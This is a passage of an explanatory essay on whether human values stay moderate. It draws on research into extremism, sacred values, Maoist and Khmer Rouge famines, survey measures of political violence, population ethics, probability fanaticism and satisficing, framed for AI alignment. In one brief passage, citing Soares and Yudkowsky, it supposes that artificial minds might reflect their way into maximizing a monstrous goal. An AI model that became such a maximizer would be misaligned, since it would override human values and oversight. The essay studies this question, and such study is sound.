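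Historical despots fathered similar numbers of children. A French diplomat reported that Moulay Ismail, who ruled Morocco from 1672 to 1727, had 1,171 children by his wives and several hundred concubines. Elisabeth Oberzaucher and Karl Grammer tested the figure with a computer simulation in 2014 and found it possible if he had sex about once a day for 32 years. His children could have been a by-product of a desire for sex or for the prestige of a vast household. Modern donors get neither from donating, so they are more likely to want descendants for their own sake.

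These men show that some people will take reproduction to an extreme, but they are very rare among the many who could attempt it. Their rarity is weaker evidence for moderation than it looks, because most men have probably never had a strong desire for genetic children they would never know, and so need no restraint to avoid fathering hundreds of them. Their behavior doesn't show whether men who do have that desire would limit it.

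Parents are more informative, because they have shown that they want children and often love the ones they have more than anything else. Few have as many as they can. In a 2023 Gallup survey, Americans put the ideal number of children in a family at 2.7 on average, which is more than they have but far below what is biologically possible. Money, time and exhaustion must partly explain why parents don't have more. They explain less among the very rich, who could pay surrogates, nannies and tutors for dozens of children but mostly have families of ordinary size.

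## What makes some people pursue one value above everything else?

Parents' other wants, such as sleep, careers and time alone, limit how many children they have. If competing values are what generally stop people from pursuing one value without limit, people should go to extremes when something weakens those values, and fanatics should be people in whom something has weakened them.

### Motivational imbalance

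Arie Kruglanski, a psychologist at the University of Maryland, has built a general theory of extremism on this idea. In *Violent Radicalism and the Psychology of Prepossession* (2018), he starts from needs that everyone shares, such as food, safety, belonging and respect. Usually all of them are active, and each limits what a person will do for the others. In motivational imbalance, one need becomes so strong that it suppresses the rest, and people consider actions that the other needs used to rule out. A starving person will eat almost anything, and a workaholic may give up health and family for success.

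In *To the Fringe and Back*, Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues (2017) also apply the theory to nonviolent extremes, including wing-suit flying, anorexic diets and Mother Teresa's self-denial. They expect extremism to be rare, because people suffer when they neglect a basic need. They also expect most extremists to return to moderation eventually, though members of militant far-right groups stay for about ten years on average.

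A similar imbalance occurs in animals. As flies get hungrier, they accept food with more bitter and possibly toxic contaminants, because their taste neurons become more sensitive to sweetness and less to bitterness. The imbalance ends when the fly has eaten. Kruglanski thinks it can last for years in humans because people learn from an ideology which acts will satisfy their dominant need, and their friends and relatives confirm the ideology and reward those who act on it. In violent extremism, he believes, the dominant need is for significance, the desire to matter.

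The laboratory evidence concerns a milder effect called goal shielding, in which concentrating on one goal makes other goals harder to bring to mind. In the experiments in *Forgetting all else* (Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski, 2002), participants named some of their own goals and then tried to recognize words as quickly as possible. A brief reminder of a goal they were committed to slowed their recognition of words for their other goals. Across six studies, the strength of this effect depended on how committed people were to the main goal. The effect was weaker for goals that helped them achieve the main one.

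Catalina Köpetz and colleagues (2011) tested whether suppressing a goal also changes what people are prepared to do. They asked students who cared equally about enjoying food and controlling their weight what they might have for lunch. Students who first did an exercise that strengthened their commitment to enjoying food listed more foods than the others, and the additional foods were tastier and more fattening. A further experiment indicated that the lists were longer because the students' weight goal had become less active.

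These experiments support the first step of the theory, but eating a richer lunch is far less extreme than carrying out a suicide attack. Other laboratories also failed to reproduce many of the priming effects that social psychologists reported in this period. Evidence about real extremists is less direct. For example, among Americans who had committed ideologically motivated crimes, those who had suffered a serious loss of significance were more likely to have used violence. That comparison leaves out the many people who suffer such losses and commit no crime.

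The theory is also hard to test because Kruglanski defines the need for significance so broadly. He counts revenge, the hope of paradise and even a fighter's salary as ways of gaining significance, so it is difficult to imagine a terrorist whose motives would contradict the theory.

### Sacred values and offers of money

The anthropologist Scott Atran and the psychologist Jeremy Ginges study people who refuse to trade a value for anything else. They call such values sacred, whether or not the values are religious. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. All the participants opposed the compromises in these deals, but 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and roughly 80 percent of the refugees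 were "moral absolutists", who rejected any such compromise however much their people might gain from it.

Each participant saw one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. In the basic version for settlers, Israel would give up 99 percent of the West Bank. In the second, the United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years. In the third, there was no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

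The money made settlers who were not absolutists less angry and less supportive of violence, as an economist would expect. It made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence, and the researchers found the same pattern among Palestinians. But symbolic concessions softened the absolutists' opposition. The odds of intense support for violence fell by three-quarters among settlers, and the odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half among Palestinian students. The concessions did not make people more confident that the deal would work.

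These were reactions to imaginary deals, and real negotiations might go differently. Still, Atran reports in a Library of Social Science article (2018) that offers of money can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians.

The absolutists were uncompromising, but they weren't maximizing anything obvious. Someone who wanted as much of the Land of Israel as possible could use $100 billion, and would gain no land from a symbolic concession by the other side. A sacred value seems to work more like a prohibition. It rules out certain trades but doesn't require people to seek ever more of anything. Sacred values can still lead to war when two groups hold incompatible prohibitions about the same place, as some Jews and Muslims do about Jerusalem's Temple Mount.

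Roughly half or more of each group held sacred values, but few people in any group ever carried out an attack. Atran and Ginges think violence becomes likely when a sacred value combines with a sense of being one with a group. They call such people "devoted actors". In 2017 Ángel Gómez, Atran and colleagues published interviews with men fighting the Islamic State in Iraq. The fighters most willing to make major sacrifices were ready to put their sacred values ahead of their families. This fits Kruglanski's theory, since love of family is among the strongest competing values people have.

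### The Great Leap Forward and the Khmer Rouge

A devoted actor usually sacrifices one life and perhaps a few others. Utopian governments have sacrificed millions.

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China and reach full communism within a few years. One slogan promised ten thousand years of happiness for three years of hard work. The government moved nearly all rural households into huge communes, abolished most private farming and sent tens of millions of peasants to make steel, much of it useless.

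The party had already removed the people most likely to object. In 1957 it had punished more than half a million critics as "rightists". When the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the Leap in 1959, Mao dismissed him and began a new purge. Local officials learned to report enormous harvests, and the state based its demands on their reports. The highest reports often contained the largest errors, which made this a case of extremal Goodhart. In 1959 the state took roughly 40 percent of the actual harvest. In Xinyang, a prefecture famous for its record claims, at least a million of the 8 million people died.

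Most estimates of the famine's deaths lie between about 15 million and 45 million. The demographer Basil Ashton and colleagues estimated 30 million, the journalist Yang Jisheng 36 million and the historian Frank Dikötter at least 45 million. Mao wanted rapid progress, and few historians think he wanted a famine. His government had silenced the people who could have told him how much harm his policies were doing. In 1961 the party began to import grain and allowed private plots again, so competing concerns did eventually influence policy again.

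The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979, wanted a purely agrarian, self-sufficient communist society. They emptied the capital, Phnom Penh, within days. They also abolished money, markets, private property, ordinary schooling and religious practice, and made families eat in communal halls. They planned to grow three metric tons of rice per hectare, about three times the prewar average. They used the saying "To keep you is no gain, to lose you is no loss" against people they considered useless.

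Starvation, disease, overwork and execution killed between 1.2 million and 2.8 million people, or 13 to 30 percent of the population, according to simulations that the demographer Patrick Heuveline published in 2015. The historian Ben Kiernan estimates that about 1.7 million died. The killing ended only when Vietnam invaded.

Kruglanski's theory fits these governments only loosely. The restraints that failed were mostly outside the leaders' minds, in critics, markets, courts and families. Mao lived comfortably during the famine, so he had hardly given up his own needs for one cause. The Khmer Rouge also had several motives. They persecuted ethnic Vietnamese and Cham Muslims, and they killed thousands of their own members suspected of treason. A government can pursue one aim to an extreme even if everyone in it has other values, provided that nobody can safely defend those values.

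### Berlin's argument

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had seen the Russian Revolution as a child, blamed most such disasters on the belief in a "final solution", an arrangement of society in which all genuine values fit together perfectly. *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988) explains why this belief is dangerous. If leaders believed they could make humanity happy and just forever, they would accept almost any sacrifice to do it. They would see anyone who resisted as ignorant or malicious, and would think it just to use force against them. People would certainly die for a perfect society that always remained in the future.

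The reasoning doesn't require certainty. Suppose a leader believes a revolution has a 1 percent chance of giving perfect lives to 10 billion future people. The expected number of beneficiaries is 100 million, so killing 10 million people to bring about the revolution would seem justified.

Berlin argued that no perfect arrangement of society exists, because liberty conflicts with equality and justice with mercy, and people must keep compromising between them. If he is right, a society that fully realized one value would have to give up others that matter just as much.

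Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, replied that belief in conflicting values has its own dangers. Some tyrants have defended their crimes by appealing to a single harmonious ideal, but others have said that values conflict, that no choice among them is uniquely correct and that their nation has simply chosen differently. Believing in a harmonious ideal also doesn't commit anyone to violence, since a pacifist can hope for a perfect society and still think it wrong to kill for it. Berlin's argument needs the further premise that no moral rule limits what people may do for the ideal. If there were a sacred prohibition on killing, the argument would fail even if the utopia were possible.

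In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and coauthors include this premise in their definition of fanaticism, which combines absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and a willingness to use any means. They argue that most people compromise and do what is convenient, while fanatics are more likely to maximize. They attribute 69 percent of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatical actors, but acknowledge that many of their judgments are debatable.

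A reader commenting on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objects that confident, apparently rational worldviews can also lead to mass killing. The reader cites Indonesia, where anti-communists killed between 500,000 and 1 million people in 1965–66 with Western encouragement. The killers were trying to prevent a revolution rather than create a perfect society, so Berlin's argument doesn't explain their actions well.

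### How rare are fanatics?

Althaus and coauthors estimate that between 500 million and 1 billion people, or 6 to 12 percent of humanity, are ideological fanatics. They base this mainly on surveys about ideological violence and stress that it is very rough. The figure probably includes many people whose harsh opinions are common where they live, such as support for executing people who leave Islam. Someone can hold such an opinion and still spend nearly all their time on work and family.

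Surveys can also exaggerate support for violence. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) examined a common question with five possible answers, four of which count as support. A person who picks at random has an 80 percent chance of appearing to support violence. If 31 percent of respondents answered at random and everyone else opposed violence, the survey would report about 25 percent support.

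The researchers described specific attacks to Americans and then checked whether they remembered the state where the attack happened. The table shows how many respondents thought a politically motivated attack was justified.

| Attack described | Failed the memory check | Passed the memory check |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a car at political opponents | 37.9% | 12.1% |
| Murder, first survey | 33.8% | 4.4% |
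| Murder, second survey | 28.3% | 5.9% |

Across four experiments with 4,904 people, Westwood and colleagues' median estimate of support for partisan violence was 2.9 percent, compared with a median of 18.5 percent in earlier estimates. Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason, whose survey question the team had criticized, responded that the new experiments also linked violent views to partisan politics and that the team had played this down.

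Newer surveys show the same gap between general and specific questions. In Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues' *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* (2026), 35.6 percent of 8,248 respondents said violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political aims, but only 1.8 percent said they would be very or completely willing to kill someone for a political aim. The first figure may include some people who took one of the aims, "to reinforce the police", to mean lawful force.

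That would be almost 5 million American adults, but careless answers could account for much of the figure. The question offered four levels of willingness, and the 1.8 percent combines the top two. If 3.6 percent of respondents answered at random, half of them would have chosen one of those two levels, enough to produce the entire 1.8 percent.

Researchers at Ohio State University used an AI interviewer to ask people what they had meant by their answers to a question about political violence. Most of those who had seemed to endorse violence had misunderstood the question, for instance by taking "force" to mean legal pressure (IDEA, *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?*, 2025). Support for murdering members of the other party was about 3 percent before the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (Good Authority, *Very few Americans support actual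 political violence*) and 1 percent in a survey taken soon afterward (Polarization Research Lab, *Americans reject political violence, but see it as an imminent threat*, 2025).

Opposition to violence may nevertheless be weakening. In *Are Democrats growing more accepting of political violence?*, Jacobson (2026) cites a survey question about whether "true American patriots" might have to resort to violence to save the country. The share who completely disagreed fell from 57 percent in December 2022 to 41 percent in December 2025, although most people who changed their answer still mostly disagreed.

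Very few people act on such views. Westwood and colleagues cite a count of 48 incidents of political violence in the United States in 2019, so probably well under 1 percent of people in a stable democracy would let a political cause override everything else in their lives. Nobody has a comparable estimate for peaceful single-minded people, such as ascetics or obsessive collectors, because surveys about violence don't detect them.

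### What fanatics show about moderation

If competing values keep most people moderate, we should expect fanatics to be people in whom one value has little competition. Kruglanski and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which ideological moderates tended to treat several values as about equally important, while extremists let one dominate. In shard theory's terms, a fanatic may be someone whose ideology triggers the same shard in almost every situation.

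Kruglanski's account only partly supports the reassuring reading. It suggests that human values don't usually become extreme on their own, but also that each value depends on the others to limit it. The need for respect is ordinary and harmless in most lives, but in his account it can lead to murder when other needs stop restraining it. People have limited control over the hunger, humiliation or group pressure that might remove this restraint.

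The share of people at risk can also change quickly. Althaus and coauthors note that Communists and Nazis together won 13 percent of the German vote in 1928 and 56 percent by 1933. Many of those voters were willing to give fanatics power without being fanatics themselves.

Foresight may not help someone who is already a fanatic. A fanatic may use it to avoid doubts, moderate friends and unwelcome evidence, just as a gambler may use it to stay out of casinos. Althaus and coauthors argue that many fanatics would like to be even more devout and unwavering than they are. If so, reflection could strengthen the dominant value instead of restoring the others.

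### A small minority in power

A rare trait can matter a great deal if it helps people gain power. Let *f* be the share of fanatics in a population, and suppose a fanatic is *k* times as likely as anyone else to seize power. The share of fanatics among those who succeed is then

*fk* / (*fk* + 1 − *f*).

If one person in a thousand is a fanatic, and fanatics are 100 times as likely as other people to gain power (*k* = 100), about 9 percent of the people who gain power will be fanatics. If one person in a hundred is a fanatic, the share rises to about half.

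Nobody has measured *k*, but there are reasons to think it is sometimes large. Althaus and coauthors observe that fanatics will use violence that others rule out, and that some will die for their cause. Lenin and Mao took power by force. Atran similarly thinks that groups can achieve far more than would be expected from their resources when some members are committed regardless of the odds.

Fanaticism also makes power harder to win and keep. Fanatics drive away possible allies, reject useful evidence and start wars they can't win, as Hitler did. Althaus and coauthors consider only three authoritarian states to be clearly ruled by fanatical ideologies: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they have about 2 percent of the world's people and 0.5 percent of its economic output.

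## Does moral reflection lead people to extreme conclusions?

Most fanatics take their ideology from a group, but a person can also reach an extreme position alone, by reasoning carefully from beliefs that nearly everyone shares. Philosophers have shown that a few plausible moral principles can together imply conclusions that most people find appalling. If people usually accepted such conclusions, reflection could lead a person with many modest, competing values to maximize a single thing.

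### From separate judgments to principles

Most people start with many separate moral judgments, for example that lying is wrong, promises matter and cruelty is bad. Systematization replaces these with a few general principles meant to explain them. In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how a mind comes to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. A preference for simplicity favors having fewer principles, while what Ngo calls conservatism favors keeping existing values.

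Suppose a woman values both honesty and kindness, and a dying friend asks her opinion of his novel, which she thinks is bad. Neither value settles which should win, so she looks for a principle that does and decides to say whatever makes people happiest overall. This principle explains why honesty and kindness are usually right, but it makes honesty only a means to happiness, so she has no reason to be honest when a lie would make people happier. Ngo gives a similar example of someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian (a person who thinks we should produce as much welfare as possible) and starts lying whenever it is useful. In shard theory's terms, negotiation among the shards can leave some of them with almost no power. Moderation that depends on competing values might therefore not survive reflection.

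The philosopher John Rawls described a more balanced procedure in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People begin with the judgments they hold most calmly and confidently, such as that slavery is unjust, and propose principles to account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they may revise either one. They continue until the principles and judgments fit together, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. The method doesn't specify how much weight to give each, so a person who cares mostly about simplicity will give up many judgments to save a principle, while a person who trusts the judgments will give up principles to keep them.

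It isn't obvious why a mind would give up its values for a principle. One of Ngo's critics argued that someone who cares about three things has no reason to start caring about a fourth just because it neatly summarizes them. Ngo replied that unsystematic values give no clear answer when they conflict, and that capable minds will try to fix parts of their thinking that don't make sense. Another participant suggested that people could settle each conflict by adding an exception. Chess players do something similar when they learn a fixed value for each piece as beginners and then, as they become experts, learn more and more situations in which those values don't apply.

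How much people systematize also varies. Ngo notes that people rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food. Even in morality, the urge seems to depend partly on education. One reply to Ngo's essay quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people a story about a man who has sex with a dead chicken and then eats it. Students at the University of Pennsylvania were as bothered by such stories as anyone else, but 73 percent tolerated this one, mostly because it harmed nobody. They were the only one of Haidt's twelve groups in which a majority tolerated it. Working-class adults a few blocks away were often puzzled to be asked for a reason.

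### Agreement on ordinary cases

Two moral principles can agree about nearly everything in daily life and still disagree about extreme cases. For example, "increase happiness minus suffering" and "reduce suffering" both imply that curing a headache is good and that torture is terrible. But suppose that 8 billion people will each have 10 units of happiness and 4 units of suffering, and that someone could painlessly end all their lives today. By the first principle, this would destroy 48 billion units of value. By the second, it would prevent 32 billion units of suffering and be the best thing anyone ever did. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this point by comparing classical utilitarians, who hold the first principle, with negative utilitarians, who hold the second. The two groups have similar thinking styles and even read the same blogs, but the classical utilitarians end up seeking bliss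 while the negative utilitarians end up seeking nothingness when they take their principles to the limit.

*The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, explains why such disagreements stay hidden. Arm strength and grip strength are closely correlated, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. Happiness is similar. Everyone agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. People learn the word from cases like these, which don't settle whether happiness means satisfaction with life or frequent good feelings. Two people who have learned slightly different concepts will agree that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, and may not notice the difference until they compare Costa Rica with Finland.

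Alexander doubts that the metaphor goes far enough for morality. A person with a very strong grip still has a fairly strong arm, but a religious believer would see a universe converted into euphoric nervous tissue as an abomination, not a close second best. Alexander therefore compares moral systems, which agree in ordinary life but diverge in extreme cases, to the rail lines of the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share one route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which train a passenger takes. After West Oakland, the lines separate, with the Red Line going to Richmond and the Green Line going to Warm Springs, far away in the opposite direction.

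Moral systems can also conflict within a single person. Alexander's moral sense amounts to following all of them at once, which is impossible when they recommend different outcomes. Any outcome that one system recommends then seems repugnant because it is so far from what the others recommend.

### The repugnant conclusion

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit showed that plausible premises about population easily lead to strange conclusions. A later version of the argument, by Michael Huemer, uses only three possible worlds. In the table, a welfare level of 0 means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, and 100 means a wonderful life.

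| World | People and their welfare | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 billion | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 101, and 990 billion at 1 | 2,000 billion | 2 |
| Z | 1,000 billion at 3 | 3,000 billion | 3 |

Everyone in A also exists in A+ and is slightly better off there. The other 990 billion people in A+ have lives that are barely worth living, and their existence harms nobody. A+ therefore seems better than A, since it is hard to see how a change that benefits everyone in A and adds only worthwhile lives could make the world worse.

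Z has the same number of people as A+, with higher total and average welfare and perfect equality, so Z seems better than A+. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A, which means that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living is better than 10 billion people with wonderful lives. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

Even if a welfare level of 3 doesn't seem so bad, the argument works just as well with a much lower one. If A+ contains 99,990 billion extra people at 0.01, its average is about 0.02, and a Z in which everyone has 0.03 is better.

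Each way of avoiding the repugnant conclusion has a drawback. A person could judge worlds by their average welfare, which makes A+ much worse than A. But *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) points out that whether it is good to have a child today may then depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt, because their welfare is part of the average. Others deny that if one world is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must be better than the third. Parfit refused to accept the conclusion and spent much of his later career looking for a theory that would avoid it. Huemer accepted it. In 2021 more than two dozen philosophers and economists published a joint statement saying that a theory may be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion.

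### Tiny chances of vast value

The philosopher Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* introduces a related argument about risk with a choice between charities. One will certainly save a single life. Another has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 people, which is 10 lives on average, so many people would choose it. But a charity with one chance in 10²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ people also saves 10 lives on average. Choosing it over the first charity means letting someone die, almost certainly for no benefit.

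Philosophers call the willingness to make such choices fanaticism. Wilkinson defines it as the view that for any guaranteed amount of value, however large, and any probability above zero, however small, some finite prize is valuable enough that a chance of winning it with that probability is better than the guarantee.

People can reach this view without believing that they should always maximize expected value. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket worth ten years that has a 99.9 percent chance of working. He then repeats the offer, each time multiplying the years by ten and the chance by 0.999.

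| Trades accepted | Years of life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99.0% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 5,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks worth taking, but a person who accepts all of them will almost certainly die that night. Anyone who accepts two premises must also accept fanaticism. The first is that a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight fall in the probability. The second is that if each ticket is better than the one before, the last is better than the first.

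The main reply is to deny the first premise by putting an upper limit on value. Suppose *x* extra years are worth *x*/(*x* + 1,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The first six trades raise the ticket's expected value from 0.001 to 0.9930, and the seventh lowers it to 0.9929. The person should therefore stop after the sixth trade, with a 99.4 percent chance of a million extra years.

It is plausible that the value of extra years of life has a limit for one person, but less plausible that the value of saving other people's lives does. With such a limit, rescuing a billion more people might count for almost nothing if enough others were already safe. Wilkinson adds that if all the good in history counts toward the limit, the right choice between two gambles today can depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt.

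Wilkinson shares the intuition against fanaticism but gives it little weight, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many respondents considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

However, fanaticism conflicts with plausible principles too. In the St. Petersburg game, a player flips a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ happy lives if this takes *n* flips. The average prize is infinite, so a fanatic values a chance to play more than any prize the game can award. Suppose a fanatic holds a slightly better version that awards one extra life. Whatever the fanatic wins, they will then give up $100 to exchange the winnings for a new ordinary game. A fanatic who foresees this will pay $50 in advance to prevent the exchange. As Kosonen explains, they are paying for something they could have had for free, since they could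 simply have kept the winnings.

*In Defence of Moderation*, by the philosopher Jacob Barrett, argues that a consistent fanatic would have to spend life chasing tiny chances of infinite value, because nobody can be completely certain that infinite value is impossible. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) defends a middle position, on which rationality permits a range of attitudes toward extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and its opposite. If Tarsney is right, a person who turns down one of the devil's offers is not necessarily making a mistake.

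### Do people act on their conclusions?

Professional ethicists spend more time on moral arguments than almost anyone. In a 2014 study, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed several hundred American professors about their moral views and behavior. Sixty percent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45 percent of other philosophers and 19 percent of professors in other fields. But 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 percent of other philosophers and 45 percent of professors in other fields, differences that were not statistically significant. Ethicists also behaved no better overall in the other areas the study examined, which included voting and keeping in touch with their mothers.

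A later study in German-speaking countries found much the same, except that ethicists there reported eating less meat. Reflection can evidently change behavior somewhat. In an experiment with more than 1,000 students at the University of California, Riverside, a class on the ethics of eating meat reduced the share of campus food purchases that contained meat from 52 to 45 percent, though most of the students' meat buying continued.

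In nine experiments with 5,776 participants, Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2022) studied what ordinary people think about population ethics. People cared about both the total and the average welfare of a population. Their concern for the average led them to approve of adding suffering people to a miserable world, as long as the newcomers suffered less than those already there. Participants gave more weight to total welfare when prompted to reflect. Reflection thus corrected one bizarre judgment by moving people toward the view that most directly implies the repugnant conclusion. However, the participants were only answering questions, and few of them would probably have accepted that conclusion.

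Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went much further. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary bet with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried was willing to take it repeatedly. Each round increases the expected number of Earths by 2 percent. After ten rounds the expected number is 1.22, but the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 840. When Cowen pointed out that this would probably end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence.

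FTX collapsed later that year, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding its customers of billions of dollars. Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm, testified that he did not think rules against lying and stealing fit within utilitarianism. This is almost exactly the change Ngo describes. But she was cooperating with prosecutors, and many people commit fraud without a philosophical reason. Bankman-Fried may have adopted principles that suited a taste for risk he already had.

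He was also unusual among people with similar principles. He belonged to the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to do as much good as they can. Two months before FTX collapsed, Holden Karnofsky, one of the movement's leading figures, warned that maximizing is dangerous when people are unsure what to maximize. Karnofsky thought most effective altruists avoided the danger by tempering their principles with ordinary moderation.

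### Rejecting a principle because of its conclusion

On the alarming reading, reflection turns a bundle of learned tendencies into a maximizer. Carlsmith quotes Nate Soares's prediction that the first artificial minds will be messy collections of parts whose behavior will depend on how they resolve their internal tensions, and observes that this describes human minds too. Yudkowsky has argued that reality corrects false beliefs, because they lead to failed predictions, but doesn't correct values in the same way. If so, a person could reason carefully toward a monstrous goal without ever encountering evidence of a mistake. Bankman-Fried would then be an early example of what more people might become if they cared more about consistency.

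The reassuring reading is that repulsion helps correct values, somewhat as failed predictions correct beliefs. People who follow an argument to a conclusion that repels them usually decide that one of its premises must be false, even if they can't say which. Rawls's method allows this, and people using it judge a new principle partly by the values it would replace. Ngo likewise thinks minds as conservative as humans would hesitate to adopt a goal their earlier selves would have found alien. Long reflection does not seem to turn most philosophers into maximizers, either. In a 2020 survey of the profession, only about three in ten accepted or leaned toward consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results.

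The behavior of ethicists is weaker evidence than it seems that human values resist extreme conclusions. A professor who condemns eating meat but does it anyway still accepts the argument, and fails to act on it because of habit and appetite. Someone with more willpower might have acted on the conclusion, whether it was admirable or monstrous.

Repulsion can also block good changes. Ngo counts extending concern from one's own circle to a far wider one as a case of systematization. Many people once found racial equality repellent, and any of them who never overruled a feeling of disgust would have kept that prejudice.

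A reader of Alexander's essay proposed keeping to situations where several moral systems agree. Another reader thought this was good advice for almost anyone who lacks the power to carry out the extreme alternatives, which includes everyone now alive. So this restraint has mainly had to stop people from endorsing extreme conclusions, and only rarely from acting on them when they had the power to succeed.

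It also works best when people can see where an argument is going. Hardly anyone would trade the devil's first ticket for his last, but a person who considers each offer separately may accept all 50,000. Someone who decided before the first trade where to stop would avoid this, even if they couldn't explain why the later trades are bad.

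## Do people seek the most, or enough?

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, thought people make most of their choices by satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a standard instead of searching for the best one. If Simon was right, people rarely search for the highest-scoring option, as argmax requires, and this would keep them away from many strange extremes. But satisficing doesn't limit how high the standard is, so someone could still hold out for a billion dollars.

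### Simon's stopping rule

Economists of Simon's time modeled people as if they chose by argmax, always picking the option with the highest value. In papers published in 1955 and 1956, Simon argued that nobody can do this, because there are too many options and people can process too little information. A satisficer looks for an option that is good enough. This requires only a way to judge each option as it turns up and an aspiration level, the standard an option must meet. *On the meaning and measurement of maximization* (Cheek and Schwartz, 2016) explains that this standard may rise as a person comes across better options.

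Suppose a woman is looking for an apartment. She scores each one from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and she counts the time and trouble of each viewing as a loss of 2 points. If she takes the first apartment that scores at least *s*, she needs 100/(100 − *s*) viewings on average, and that apartment scores (100 + *s*)/2 on average.

| Her standard | Average viewings | Average score of the apartment | Cost of searching | Score minus cost |
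|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 4 | 71 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 20 | 75 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 40 | 57.5 |
| 99 | 100 | 99.5 | 200 | −100.5 |

Her best standard is 80. If she has found an apartment that scores exactly 80, one more viewing would improve on it by 2 points on average, the same amount that the viewing subtracts. If she insists on 99, she gets a nearly perfect apartment but needs so many viewings that she ends up worse off than if she had never looked.

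Satisficing can therefore be the best policy for someone who wants as much as possible but loses points with each viewing. A woman who stops at 80 may be content with 80, or she may want 100 but lose too much by searching further. We could tell which if each viewing subtracted only 0.02 points. The best standard for a woman who wants 100 would then rise to 98, and she would view 50 apartments on average, whereas a woman who is content with 80 would still stop at 80.

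Simon gave the less reassuring explanation that people satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize". If that is the only reason, people should become less moderate as technology makes it easier to search for better options.

### Maximizers and satisficers

The psychologist Barry Schwartz suspected that people differ in whether they seek the most or settle for enough. In *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002) asked 1,747 students and adults how far they agreed with 13 statements, such as "I never settle for second best", on a scale from 1 to 7. Average scores ran from 1.15 to 6.62, with a mean of 3.88, close to the middle of the scale. People with higher scores tended to be less happy (a correlation of −0.25), more depressed (0.34) and more prone to regret (0.52). The link with happiness is modest, accounting for about 6 percent of the variation. It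 might also run the other way, with unhappiness making people keep looking for something better.

In *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006) followed 548 students at 11 American colleges and universities as they looked for jobs in their final year. The half with higher maximizing scores found jobs that paid $44,515 on average, compared with $37,085 for the other half. But the higher scorers were less satisfied with their jobs (7.02 against 7.58 on a nine-point scale) and felt worse throughout the search. The salary analysis covers only about a quarter of the original students, because many had dropped out of the study or not yet accepted a job.

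Even the maximizers did not search very widely. Outside the top-ranked universities, the typical maximizer planned to apply for 20 jobs and the typical satisficer for 10. Both numbers are near the top of the optimizer's curse table, where errors in judgment do limited damage.

Researchers disagree about what the scale measures. Agreeing that "renting videos is really difficult" may reveal indecision more than a desire for the best. Cheek and Schwartz reviewed 11 published measures of maximizing, which define it in conflicting ways. They describe an analysis of more than 5,000 people by Nenkov and colleagues (2008), who split the original scale into high standards, searching for alternatives and difficulty deciding. High standards were unrelated to happiness or depression, but people who scored higher on the other two parts tended to report more regret and less satisfaction with life. Some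 later scales left out indecision and others left out high standards, so "maximizers" in two studies may have little in common.

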